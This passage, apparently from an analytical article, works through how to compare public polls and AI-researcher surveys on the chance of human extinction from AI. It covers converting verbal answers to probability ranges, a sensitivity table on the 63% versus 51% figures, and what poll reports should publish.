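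Public First's March 2023 survey suggests the opposite. Its question also covered 100 years, but respondents chose from six options. Their median was 1%, well below the researchers' median of 5%, and fewer than half of the respondents can have answered 10% or more.

In the same year, Americans looked more worried than AI researchers in one survey and less worried in another, even though both surveys collected numerical estimates. We therefore can't expect a verbal poll to settle which group is more worried.

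A pollster who only needs to know what share of each group puts the risk at or above some threshold could ask both groups, "Do you think the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is at least 10%?" Respondents would only have to decide whether the chance is above or below one number. Seeing 10% might lead them to think the risk is substantial, so the pollster should randomly assign respondents to see 1%, 10% or 50%.

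### Comparing converted medians as ranges

When the public has answered only in words, the analyst can convert the median answer into a range of probabilities and check whether the expert median falls inside it. In Politico's poll, the median answer among people who gave one was "moderate risk", which, with generous limits, could mean anything from 0.1% to 50%. The researchers' latest median of 10% is inside that range, so this comparison can't show which group's median is higher.

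A range is useful for comparison when the expert estimate falls outside it. For Rethink Priorities' question about the next ten years, the three pairs of thresholds tried earlier gave public medians from 0.24% to 4.8%. AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at about 0.02%, roughly one-twelfth of the lowest public median.

But the bottom of that range depends on a guess that "not at all likely" means at most 1%. If the cutoff were 0.1%, the bottom would be far lower. Comparing converted medians is therefore the weakest of the four approaches, though often the only one possible with a published verbal poll.

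### Setting 63% of Americans beside 51% of researchers

In Politico's poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a "moderate risk" that AI would destroy humanity. The nearest figure for researchers is the 51% who gave extinction or severe disempowerment a chance of 10% or more. Both are shares of people, but setting them side by side requires several assumptions:

- Everyone who answered "moderate risk" or above puts the probability at 10% or more, and everyone who chose a weaker answer puts it below 10%.
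- Respondents took "risk" to mean how probable the event is, and not how terrible it would be.
- "Destroying humanity" means the same as extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.
- Both groups had a similar period in mind. AI Impacts gave some of its researchers a limit of 100 years and the others none.
- Researchers' views in December 2024 are a fair guide to their views in September 2026.

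The analyst must also decide what to do with the 15% of Americans who answered "don't know". Leaving them out raises the public's share from 63% to 74% (63 ÷ 85). Counting them as below 10% keeps it at 63%.

The assumption about "moderate risk" is the easiest to test, because an analyst can work out how wrong it would have to be to reverse the comparison. The table still depends on the assumptions that everyone who gave a stronger answer puts the risk at 10% or more and that everyone who gave a weaker answer puts it below 10%.

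| "Moderate risk" respondents who are at 10% or more | Public share, leaving out "don't know" | Public share, counting "don't know" as below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 63% |
| Half | 59% | 50% |
| A quarter | 51% | 44% |
| None | 44% | 37% |

If the analyst leaves out the people who didn't know, the share of the public who put the probability at 10% or more is higher than the researchers' 51% as long as more than about a quarter of the "moderate risk" group put it that high. If she counts the people who didn't know as below 10%, more than about 54% of the "moderate risk" group would have to put it that high.

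Reaching a quarter is less certain than it sounds, because the poll offered no option between "very small risk" and "moderate risk". A person who put the chance at 3% and didn't want to call it very small had to choose "moderate risk". Some people may also have chosen "significant risk" while putting the chance below 10%, because they were thinking of how much would be lost.

The difference in dates weakens the case that the public is more worried than researchers. The researchers' share rose by four or five points in the 14 months between the last two surveys. If it kept rising at that pace, it would have reached about 58% by September 2026. The public's share would then be higher only if nearly half of the "moderate risk" group put the risk at 10% or more, even after excluding people who didn't know.

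The 10% cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. AI Impacts reports the share of researchers at or above it, but nobody has shown that "moderate risk" begins there. If it begins at 25%, the matching share is 26%, and the gap is much wider. If it begins at 1%, the matching share must be well above 51%, and the gap could disappear.

The poll doesn't show what probability people meant by "moderate risk", so it can't establish that the public is more worried than researchers. If most of those who gave that answer meant at least 10%, then a larger share of the public than of researchers saw a chance of at least 10%.

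### What a poll report should publish

Pollsters could make these comparisons much easier with little effort if their reports printed the exact question, including any time limit or condition, and all the answer options in the order respondents saw them. A reader who has only the news outlets' paraphrases of Politico's question can't tell whether it used "could" or "will".

The report should also give the share who chose each option, including "don't know", before combining any. A reader who has only the 63% can't calculate the 74% or see that 17% chose the strongest answer. The report should include the questions asked just before, the survey dates, and how the pollster recruited people and weighted their answers.

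If respondents gave numbers, the report should include the median, the mean, the share who answered exactly zero, and the shares who answered at least 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. It should also specify whether respondents typed a number, moved a slider or chose from a list, and whether they could give values below 1%. Conditional forecasts should include the condition in the same sentence as the number, as in "10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid".

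A pollster who converts verbal answers into numbers should publish the value or range used for each phrase, explain where those numbers came from, and show how the result changes with other reasonable values. The pollster should report the original verbal result first, so that readers don't mistake the converted numbers for respondents' own answers.

Publishing the anonymised individual answers would help most. Grace and colleagues did this for their survey, along with the full set of questions. Anyone who thinks that "moderate risk" begins at 3% can use their data to count the researchers who answered 3% or higher.
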